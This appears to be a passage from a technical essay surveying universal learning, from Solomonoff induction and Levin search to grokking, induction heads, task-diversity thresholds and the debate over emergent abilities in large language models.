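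If a program of $N$ bits generates the sequence without any randomness, a predictor that always picks the likelier symbol makes at most $N$ mistakes. Each mistake rules out programs with at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and the true program's weight of $2^{-N}$ always remains, so there can be no more than $N$ halvings. For random sequences, let $\mu$ be the true source and $K(\mu)$ the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Solomonoff proved that

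$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{a \in \{0,1\}} \big(M(a \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \le K(\mu) \ln 2$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the sequence before step $t$. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the squared errors add up to at most 693 on average, however long the sequence, so the predictions eventually become almost perfect.

This guarantee covers every computable source at once, so Solomonoff induction is a universal learner in a strong sense. It depends on the choice of $U$, as one would expect from the earlier cases. If a 500-bit program translates between two universal machines, switching from one to the other can increase $K(\mu)$ by as much as 500 bits. The switch makes little difference in the long run but can completely change the first few hundred predictions.

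Solomonoff induction also cannot run on any computer. Some programs print the first few symbols correctly and then stop printing, and determining whether they will ever print another is as hard as the halting problem. A computer can approach $M$ from below by running more programs for longer, but it cannot in general compute how close its estimate is.

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs it on the sequence so far and then outputs the symbol to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor is wrong at every step. Universal prediction therefore differs from universal computation, since a universal Turing machine is itself a Turing machine.

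There is an endless series of computable predictors, each more general than the last, but none of them is universal. For any computable predictor, a program only slightly longer than the predictor can generate a sequence that it fails to learn. A predictor that learns every sequence generated by a program of up to $n$ bits must therefore be roughly $n$ bits long or longer. Shane Legg proved this in 2006, and also proved that such predictors exist for every $n$.

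### No free lunch

David Wolpert proved in 1996 that if every possible function is equally likely, all learners have the same average error on inputs they have not seen. This result, the no-free-lunch theorem, seems to rule out universal learners. Suppose a learner has seen the correct outputs for six of the eight patterns of three binary inputs. Four functions still fit, one for each way of filling in the other two outputs. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets one of the two right on average across these four functions.

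Solomonoff induction is consistent with this because it does not treat all functions as equally likely. A uniform average over all functions gives nearly all the weight to those with no short description. Fewer than one string in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs. For a typical string of a million bits, the shortest program also has about a million bits, so the guarantee allows a mistake on every bit.

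PAC learning avoids the theorem differently, by assuming that the true function belongs to a known, limited class. If the class contained every function on a large set of inputs, no learner given a small number of examples could beat random guessing, so boosting would have no weak learners to combine.

Neither the theory of boosting nor that of Solomonoff induction shows that the world is simple enough for its assumptions to hold. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that a universal learner, like a universal machine, is universal only for some class. It does not show that general-purpose learning is impossible, unless there is reason to think that the problems people face resemble functions chosen at random.

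### Three rates of learning

A PAC guarantee bounds the error on the worst distribution for a given number of examples. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet and colleagues (2020) studied how quickly the error falls as the number of examples grows and the distribution stays fixed. "Universal" here means that the same rate applies to every distribution, though the constants may depend on the distribution. They found that, apart from trivial cases, every class of functions has one of three rates. The table gives a standard example of each.

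| Class | Best rate for $n$ examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" from some cut-off upwards, for whole numbers | Exponential, such as $e^{-n}$ | A learner can put the cut-off at the smallest "yes" it has seen. It makes no more mistakes once it has seen the smallest that can occur, and the chance of missing that number falls exponentially |
| The same, for real numbers | Linear, $1/n$ | There is always a gap between the examples on either side of the cut-off, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ |
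| All functions of whole numbers | Arbitrarily slow | Known labels reveal nothing about the others, and the distribution can make unseen numbers common for as long as desired |

Intermediate levels are clearly missing here, since no class has a best rate of, say, $1/n^2$ or $1/\sqrt n$. The theorem assumes that functions in the class can fit the labels exactly or with an error as small as desired. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) proves that the same three rates are the only possible ones for any fixed number of labels.

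It also notes that every class is learnable in this sense, because a single learner's error can approach zero on every distribution, even if the class contains all functions. Eventually learning everything is therefore a weak property, and the interesting differences between learners are in speed.

### Gradient descent as a universal learner

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Universal approximation theorems leave open whether gradient descent finds good weights. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that if some polynomial-time algorithm can learn a type of function from examples, then a network of polynomial size can learn it too, with almost the same accuracy. The network learns by stochastic gradient descent, which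 updates the weights after each example, and it can tolerate a small amount of noise in the updates.

Abbe and Sandon's theorem relies on a network and initial weights designed to emulate the chosen algorithm. Training then changes certain weights that serve as the algorithm's memory. In effect, the initial weights are a program that gradient descent runs. The theorem therefore resembles a proof that a card game is Turing-complete. It shows that gradient descent places no fundamental limit on efficient learning, but it has little bearing on ordinary networks, which start from random weights.

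Abbe and Sandon also proved that the result fails for gradient descent that averages over all the examples, or over large batches, if the updates are noisy. Their main example is parity functions, which output 1 if an odd number of inputs in some hidden subset are 1. With 100 inputs there are about $10^{30}$ possible subsets. Standard algebra can identify the right one from little more than 100 examples, because each example gives one equation about the subset. But any two different parities agree on exactly half of all possible examples, so the average gradient is nearly the same whichever subset is correct. The differences are typically around $10^{-15}$, and even slight noise hides them. No choice of starting weights avoids this problem, but networks can learn parities that depend on only a few inputs, often quite suddenly.

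The two results differ because they assume different numerical precision. In 2021 Abbe and colleagues showed that gradient descent can emulate any efficient learner if its precision is fine enough for the number of examples it averages at each step. If the precision is too coarse, gradient descent can use only overall statistics of the data, which are not enough to learn parities. Its universality, like that of recurrent networks, therefore depends on digits that noise can destroy.

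### Training on the output of random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to approximate Solomonoff induction by training ordinary networks on suitable data. If a universal machine runs random programs, its output sequences follow the distribution $M$, so a network that learned to predict them perfectly would perform Solomonoff induction. To make this computable, they limited the programs' length and running time. In principle, raising these limits, along with the network's size and the amount of data, brings its predictions closer and closer to $M$.

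Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote the programs in BrainPhoque, a minimal language with seven instructions. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed up to 256 symbols. They trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network, in three sizes each, on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences. Larger models generally predicted better. All the models beat a baseline derived from the lengths of the programs that produced the sequences, although they describe this baseline as rather loose.

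For a stricter test, they trained models on sequences in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of recent ones. Unlike $M$, the best possible predictor for these sequences is practical to compute, and the largest transformer and one of the large recurrent networks matched it. Transformers trained on BrainPhoque programs also did slightly better on the 15 tasks from Delétang and colleagues' earlier study, which suggests that they had learned something generally useful. However, the transformers again failed on sequences longer than those in training.

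These results do not establish that any model was close to universal, and Grau-Moya and colleagues do not claim this. They call it unrealistic to assume that a network can represent the target and that training will find it. Performance also improved gradually with model size. In addition, the training data contain few complicated programs. If all seven instructions are equally likely, a particular program of ten instructions turns up about once in 280 million attempts, and the whole training run contained 64 million sequences. Ignoring that program would barely affect the network's average score, whereas Solomonoff's guarantee covers every program. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) addresses this issue by studying how robust learned predictors are in the worst case for each source, and after training on a finite number of sequences.

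Random programs also have little to do with the tasks that people care about. The odds that one prints a chess program or the works of Shakespeare are negligible. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that changing the probabilities of different programs preserves universality under mild conditions, which include giving every program some chance. A designer can therefore favour useful programs. In their experiments, a better choice of probabilities raised the share of "interesting" programs 137-fold.

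### Time as the measure of a universal solver

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a universal method for solving problems whose solutions a program can check, such as finding a proof or writing code that passes given tests. The method can run on any computer. It runs all possible programs in parallel, giving a program of $\ell$ bits a share $2^{-\ell}$ of the time, and checks every answer they produce. If the best program for a task has $\ell$ bits and takes $T$ steps, the search takes about $2^{\ell}\,T$ steps.

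Levin's search is a short program that learns nothing, yet it eventually solves every solvable problem of this kind. It is useless in practice because it is too slow. If the best program has 100 bits, the search is about $10^{30}$ times slower than that program. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, conclude that learning in this setting saves time but does not make new problems solvable. A learner can use experience to give useful programs shorter codes, for instance by storing a common subroutine under a short name. If this shortens the code for a solution by 20 bits, the search becomes about a million times faster.

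They prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the amount of information the training data share with the solution, so each relevant bit can double the speed. On this account, a solver is universal from the start and can become useful gradually.

For systems that make random choices, as language models do, Achille and Soatto measure time by dividing the length of a successful attempt by its probability. Suppose a machine has to find a password of $n$ bits. If it guesses the first $k$ bits and searches through the rest, an attempt takes only $2^{n-k}$ steps but succeeds with probability $2^{-k}$. The ratio is $2^n$ for every $k$, so guessing does not make the search faster. They also show that repeatedly sampling complete chains of thought can be very inefficient, because a few attempts may run for an extremely long time. Keeping several attempts open and dividing the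 time among them works better.

They also prove that a solver within a constant factor of the best method for every checkable task must be able to simulate any Turing machine, because "output what this machine outputs" is itself such a task. They infer that a model trained on a sufficiently general set of tasks will necessarily learn to simulate a universal machine. This goes beyond what they prove, since the theorem requires success on all tasks and any training set is finite.

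They also prove that the complexity of the process that generates data limits how much the data can speed up a solver, so a universal solver would learn nothing from data drawn from Solomonoff's distribution $M$. This appears to conflict with training on random programs, mostly because their solver already has a universal distribution over programs built in, whereas Grau-Moya and colleagues' networks have to learn to approximate one.

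Achille and Soatto warn that a system can score better without having learned more. Given enough computing power, it could solve checkable problems by brute force, and they call such a system a "savant". They therefore propose measuring intelligence by success per unit of time or computation, rather than by accuracy alone.

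## Small networks that learn suddenly

The theorems on boosting and Solomonoff induction bound how well a learner eventually does, but mostly don't describe how its performance changes during training. In several experiments with small networks, performance stays near chance for a long time and then rises quickly. Because the networks are small, researchers can check whether the change inside them is as sudden as the change in their scores. The experiments that also vary the number of tasks in the training data come closest to a jump in generality, because the network goes from handling only the tasks it has seen to handling new ones.

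### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the tables of mathematical operations. One operation was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96 as hours do on a clock. The network was trained on half of the possible equations, with an arbitrary symbol for each number, and tested on the rest. It got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalising to the others until about step 100,000. Its accuracy on them became nearly perfect only around step one million. Power and colleagues named this late generalisation "grokking".

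The rise took up roughly nine-tenths of the run, though it looks abrupt on a logarithmic time axis. The delay also depends on the amount of data. On a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, with 25 to 30 per cent of the equations in the training set, removing a further 1 per cent lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, accuracy on the training equations and on the unseen ones rose roughly together. For some operations, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, the network did not generalise in the time allowed, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

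Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network turns addition into rotation. For a frequency $k$, it represents the number $a$ by the sine and cosine of the angle $2\pi ka/113$. It combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs to get those of the summed angle, then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

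$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

Every term equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, barely less than the right answer. This network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they all have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five from the network's output raised its error significantly, while removing everything else reduced its error by 70 per cent.

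Once they knew the algorithm, they could measure how far the network had got with it at earlier stages. "Restricted loss" is the network's error when its output keeps only the five frequencies. "Excluded loss" is its error on the training pairs without those frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to depend on rotation rather than memory. Training fell into three phases, measured in epochs, or passes through the training data:

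| Epochs | Phase | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | The network fits the training pairs without using the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, but error on unseen pairs stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | The network loses its memorised answers, and error on unseen pairs drops suddenly |

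The last phase depends on weight decay, a standard technique that keeps shrinking all the weights slightly. Rotation needs smaller weights than memorisation, so weight decay favours rotation once it works. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure.

Most of the new mechanism was therefore in place before the score changed. But researchers can calculate the two measures only once they know which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot predict when the change will happen. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which networks trained with different settings learned qualitatively different mechanisms. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the appearance of the frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which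 the random starting weights favour some parts of a network over others.

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic, so the delay is not a fixed property of these tasks. The paper attributes the delay to the overall size of the weights. A network with large weights can fit the training data, but error on new data is low only within a certain range of sizes, so a network that starts above this range generalises late. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found the same delay in linear regression and other methods that do not use neural networks.

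The gain in generality from grokking is also very limited. The network in Nanda and colleagues' experiment learned only to add any two numbers modulo 113.

### Sparse parities

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied how gradient descent learns parity functions that depend on only a few inputs. If three of 50 inputs matter, there are 19,600 possible subsets of three, and the parity of any wrong subset matches the correct answer only half the time. In most of their networks, error stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then fell rapidly to zero.

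The evidence suggests that the sudden learning is not a random search finally succeeding, although it looks like one. None of a million runs succeeded unusually early, as some would in a random search. The time to success also depended heavily on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network received.

The gradient is larger for the weights of the relevant inputs from the start, long before the error falls. Suppose a single ReLU unit has five inputs, each +1 or −1, all its weights are 1, and the label is the product of two of the inputs. Averaged over all 32 input patterns, the size of the gradient is 3/16 for each of the two relevant weights and 1/16 for each of the other three. With $n$ inputs of which $k$ matter, the difference shrinks roughly as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so detecting it takes around $n^{k-1}$ examples.

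Barak and colleagues also analysed an idealised network in which a steady process produces a sudden drop in error. It multiplies $k$ weighted sums, each over a separate group of inputs that contains one relevant input. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. If $k$ is 4 and they all start at 1, each weight $w$ follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^3$$

The weight takes 0.375 units of time to grow from 1 to 2, a quarter of that to reach 4, and a quarter of that again to reach 8. Meanwhile, the irrelevant inputs obscure its effect. With 100 inputs in each group, they typically add or subtract about 10, and the relevant weight does not reach 10 until 99 per cent of the training time has passed.

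This transition becomes sharper as the groups grow. Barak and colleagues proved that the share of training time the network spends with an error of at least 49 per cent approaches 100 per cent. For $k = 4$, the remaining share shrinks at least in inverse proportion to the size of the groups. In ordinary networks, they found that the distance of the weights from their starting values grew gradually throughout the plateau.

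However, the plateau depends on the network's design. In two of the tested designs, both wide networks with polynomial activations, error started falling straight away.

Transformers show a similar pattern. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports on shallow transformers that learned tasks such as adding up the numbers in a moving window. Their attention gradually shifted towards the right positions before the error suddenly dropped.

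### Induction heads

In-context learning means that a model picks up a pattern or a task from its input without changing its weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) linked much of it to induction heads, a type of attention head. Each attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and gather different information. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs".

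The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token to the next position, and the second uses these copies to find the match. The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, even in random sequences, so it is a general rule rather than a stored list of phrases.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This advantage grew quickly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, which for large models is the first 1 or 2 per cent. A typical correct token was at most about 1.2 times as probable at the later position as at the earlier one before this period, and about 1.5 times as probable for the rest of training. Induction heads formed during the same period.

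The final advantage was about the same in models of very different sizes, so there is no sign that the change gets larger as models grow. The number of layers mattered more. One-layer models, which cannot combine two heads in sequence, never went through the change. Olsson and colleagues then altered the design so that a head could match on the previous token directly, and one-layer models developed in-context learning too. This is close to a jump caused by adding one part, although they chose the part with this mechanism in mind.

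In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning is mostly correlational. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, too few to show how abrupt the change was.

Later experiments looked at how the heads form. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, held parts of a network fixed during training and identified three smaller circuits that interact to produce the sudden change. If a mechanism needs all its parts, the first ones to form may barely improve the score. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that changes along only three directions in the space of weights account for the formation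 of an induction head in a simplified transformer. The head's formation time grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

### From memorising tasks to learning new ones

Induction heads copy patterns, which is a narrow kind of learning. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues tried to train a network that could learn to classify images it had never seen from only the examples in its input.

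Kirsch and colleagues made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the pixels by multiplying them by a random matrix and shuffled the ten labels, so that images of a 3 might all carry the label 7. A transformer received a sequence of up to 100 images from one task and had to predict each image's label from the images and labels before it. They varied the number of tasks and the size of the model, then tested each model on scramblings that were not in its training data.

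A feed-forward network that saw only one image at a time served as a comparison. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size, and it never generalised to new ones. The transformers behaved in three different ways as the number of training tasks increased:

- With few tasks, they memorised them all. They classified the first image of a familiar task as well as the last, so further examples made no difference.
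- With more tasks, they used the examples to identify which familiar task they were facing. Their accuracy improved over the sequence, but only on tasks from training.
- With many tasks and a large enough model, they improved over the sequence on new tasks too. In the main experiment this took at least 8,192 tasks.

Identifying a familiar task is an intermediate stage, since the network uses its examples but cannot learn anything new from them. The step from there to learning new tasks was more abrupt. Kirsch and colleagues trained a small transformer on several different numbers of tasks, with 32 runs for each number, each starting from different random weights. Almost all the runs fell into two separate groups, those that had memorised and those that had generalised. Some runs began to generalise at about 6,000 tasks, and all of them did at larger numbers. Averaging the runs would therefore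 make the change look more gradual than it is in any single network.

This is perhaps the best evidence in these experiments for a learner with nothing in between. But all the repeated runs used one model size, so they do not show whether the split gets cleaner in larger models. The transition was much smoother when Kirsch and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

Models also improved suddenly during training. With many tasks, a model's error barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Larger batches of tasks shortened this plateau. It disappeared when a fraction of the tasks in each batch had the same labelling, because the model could memorise that labelling first and then move smoothly on to learning. The abruptness was therefore partly a result of how the training data was mixed.

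The resulting learner generalised beyond its training data, but not equally well to everything. The table compares its accuracy on the 100th image, after 99 labelled examples, with that of a classifier trained on the same examples by ordinary gradient descent. Guessing gives about 10 per cent.

| Test images | Transformer | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 62.2% | 50.8% |
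| KMNIST Japanese characters | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| Ten random images that keep recurring | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| SVHN house numbers | 14.6% | 10.2% |

The transformer had trained only on digits, so its results on clothing and Japanese characters are impressive. Its results on photographs were poor partly because 99 examples are too few to learn much about photographs without prior knowledge. When Kirsch and colleagues passed the images through a network already trained on photographs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to about 45 per cent. The transformer also worked only on problems that fit the same input and output format, and it could not process the millions of examples that ordinary learning algorithms often use.

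Across several designs, a network's memory predicted its ability to learn new tasks more accurately than its number of parameters did. Memory here means the amount of information the network could carry forward while processing its examples. Transformers benefit because attention gives them access to all their earlier input.

### A threshold in task diversity

Perfect learning is hard to define for image tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues used linear regression, where they could calculate the best possible predictions. Each task is a hidden list $\mathbf{w}$ of eight numbers. A transformer sees up to 16 examples, each made of a random input $\mathbf{x}$ and a target $y = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ plus noise, and predicts each target from its input and the earlier pairs. The researchers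 drew the training data from a fixed set of $M$ tasks and varied $M$ from a few to about a million.

They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The first assumes that the task is one of the $M$ in the training set, and averages them after giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. No predictor does better on the training tasks. The second is ridge regression, which is optimal if $\mathbf{w}$ can be any list drawn from a bell curve:

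$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = (\mathbf{X}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{X} + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{X}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{y}$$

Here $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ hold the example inputs and targets, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix.

For instance, suppose each task is a single number $w$. The training tasks were $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, the noise variance is 0.25, and the new task is $w = 3$. After one example with $x = 1$ and $y = 3$, the first predictor's estimate is almost exactly 1, the closer of the two training tasks, and more examples never raise it above 1. Ridge regression estimates 2.4 after that one example and 2.93 after ten like it.

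With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor, doing as well as possible on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks increased further, it gradually moved towards ridge regression. At 1,024 tasks it did better than the first predictor on new tasks but worse than ridge regression, and at $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks it matched ridge regression even on new tasks far from any in training. Measured by performance, the transition therefore spans a 500-fold range in the number of tasks.

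Raventós and colleagues found a much narrower threshold by training on more examples of each task. With fewer than $2^{14}$ tasks, more training made the transformer more like the memorising predictor and worse on new tasks. With more than $2^{15}$ tasks, more training made it more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training error. They infer that the gradual change in performance would become sharp with unlimited training on each task. They extrapolated this from batch sizes of 256, 512 and 1,024 and from doubling the length of training, but both methods gave the same threshold.

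Training also progressed differently on the two sides of the threshold. In a smaller model, whose threshold was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, networks trained on few tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it as they memorised. The time before they turned away grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled it. With more than 1,024 tasks, the networks kept approaching ridge regression for all two million steps.

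The threshold depended on the problem and the model. It roughly doubled each time the length of $\mathbf{w}$ doubled, from $2^{14}$ tasks for eight numbers to $2^{16}$ for 32. This increase is modest, given that the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also worsened performance. Making the smaller model deeper or wider raised the threshold, presumably because a larger network can memorise more. A larger network therefore does not always generalise from fewer tasks, although Kirsch and colleagues found that a network needs a certain size to learn new tasks at all.

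Above the threshold, the transformer can solve essentially any regression task of the kind it trained on, including infinitely many it has never seen, so it is universal in that limited sense. But those tasks involve only linear functions with a fixed number of inputs, and nothing in the experiment suggests that crossing the threshold helps with any other kind of problem. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear even how to count the tasks in ordinary text, so their threshold cannot be applied directly to language models.

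### Competition between strategies

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports a switch from memorising to generalising across many versions of linear regression and of a task based on drawing balls from urns. How sharp the switch looks depends on the measure. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) predicts a crossover at about 40 tasks for a problem with 24 dimensions, and finds it between 24 and 48 tasks. Yet the gap between performance on old and new tasks narrows steadily as task diversity increases. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) sets the boundary between memorising and generalising where error on new data is six times the training error, and treats this boundary as a rough estimate.

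*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) explains how gradual changes can lead to a sudden switch. A circuit that memorises and a circuit that generalises develop in the same network and compete. More varied data slow down the memorising circuit but hardly affect the generalising one. Suppose the generalising circuit always takes 10,000 steps to form. If the memorising circuit takes 9,000 steps with one set of tasks and 11,000 with a slightly more varied set, the generalising circuit forms first only with the second set, although neither speed has changed much.

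There is another threshold at higher diversity in the same analysis, probably with a different cause. A network can infer which training task it has been given only if it has the capacity to represent all of them, and above some number of tasks it doesn't. The switch can therefore look like a race or a shortage of capacity, depending on which threshold an experiment crosses.

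## Large language models and emergent abilities

Most evidence about sudden change in large language models comes from comparing models of different sizes, because each model costs so much that its developer usually trains it only once. By contrast, researchers can train a small network dozens of times and see how the results vary.

A language model's pre-training loss falls along a regular curve as developers add parameters, data and computing power. The loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in ordinary text. Wei, Tay and colleagues note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that this curve spans more than seven orders of magnitude. But the loss is an average over every kind of text, and the score on a particular task may change very differently as models grow.

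### Abilities that appear at a certain size

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Scores stay near chance up to some model size and then rise well above chance, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. Many of their examples use few-shot prompting, which places a few solved problems before the question in the input. The table gives the size at which some of these abilities first appeared in particular model families.

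| Task | Family | Parameters | Arithmetic operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| The same with four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion | $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ |
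| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540 billion | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |

The last row shows that a failure at one model size can be misleading. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. PaLM later succeeded by being larger, without the major changes they had proposed.

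Some techniques also help only large models. Asking for a chain of thought improved answers only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models with about 100 billion parameters better at new tasks, but made models with 8 billion or fewer worse. Another group soon got this fine-tuning to work in smaller models of a different design.

Wei and colleagues do not claim that any ability requires a particular model size. Three-digit arithmetic appeared at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but at 68 billion in LaMDA, and the researchers expect better training data to lower such thresholds. The models are also far apart in size. PaLM, for example, had versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so a score that jumps from one version to the next might have risen gradually at the sizes in between.

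### All-or-nothing scores

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most reported jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has $L$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

$$\text{chance of a perfect answer} = p^L \qquad\qquad \text{average number of errors} = L(1-p)$$

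For an answer with 20 steps, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Steps right on average | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

From the first row to the second, the model gets only two more steps right on average, but perfect answers become about ten times as common. A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers therefore makes steady improvement look like a sudden new ability.

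Multiple-choice questions have a similar effect. If a model's probability for the right answer to a two-option question rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. Its Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and that probability, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The share of perfect answers rose sharply with size. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong digits, improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was sometimes exactly right. A small test can miss this, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts has a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

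Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified there. That figure alone does not prove that the jumps would disappear under other metrics, but LaMDA's jumps in multiple-choice accuracy did disappear when they използed the Brier score on the same tasks. They also created "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

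Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the emergence of abilities to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to almost certain over a small part of the training.

### Why a smooth metric may not settle it

Jason Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want exact answers. Somebody who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. A smooth metric would matter more if it could predict when models will start to give exact answers, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He and his colleagues had found that loss on several tasks improved in small models while their scores stayed near chance, but they could not predict from this at what size the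 scores would rise.

Windows on Theory adds that many real tasks consist of steps that must all succeed, and that people often cannot identify the steps until somebody has solved the task. So even an exact forecast of a model's loss may not reveal which new tasks it will be able to do.

Both replies seem right, but they don't show that the model itself jumps. They concern the usefulness and predictability of an ability, and the arithmetic above shows that a useful ability can arrive quickly and unpredictably while everything inside the model changes gradually. To show a jump in the model, the jump must still appear when the metric changes. Wei gives one example, transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss itself bends sharply at a certain model size.

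### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their pre-training loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. A small model trained on enough text can therefore gain an ability that at first seemed to require a larger one. For example, LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

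On eight of the 12 sets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. These four were MMLU and a Chinese set of exam questions, plus the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. Du and colleagues describe the shared threshold as surprising, given how different the tasks are.

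Du and colleagues rescored the two sets of exam questions with continuous metrics. The probability that the model gave to the right answer also stayed flat until about the same loss, but the Brier score improved earlier. They warn that a better Brier score does not always mean that the model is getting better at the task. If a model puts all its probability on a wrong answer to a question with four options, its Brier score, the sum of the squared errors over the options, is 2. If it learns to give each option equal probability, the score improves to 0.75, although the model still doesn't favor the right answer.

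These results count against the view that every threshold comes from the metric. But Du and colleagues found that performance begins to rise only gradually once the loss falls below 2.2, with no sign that the model suddenly masters the whole task.

### Two groups of outcomes

Most graphs of performance against model size show only one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers, with different random starting weights. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed.

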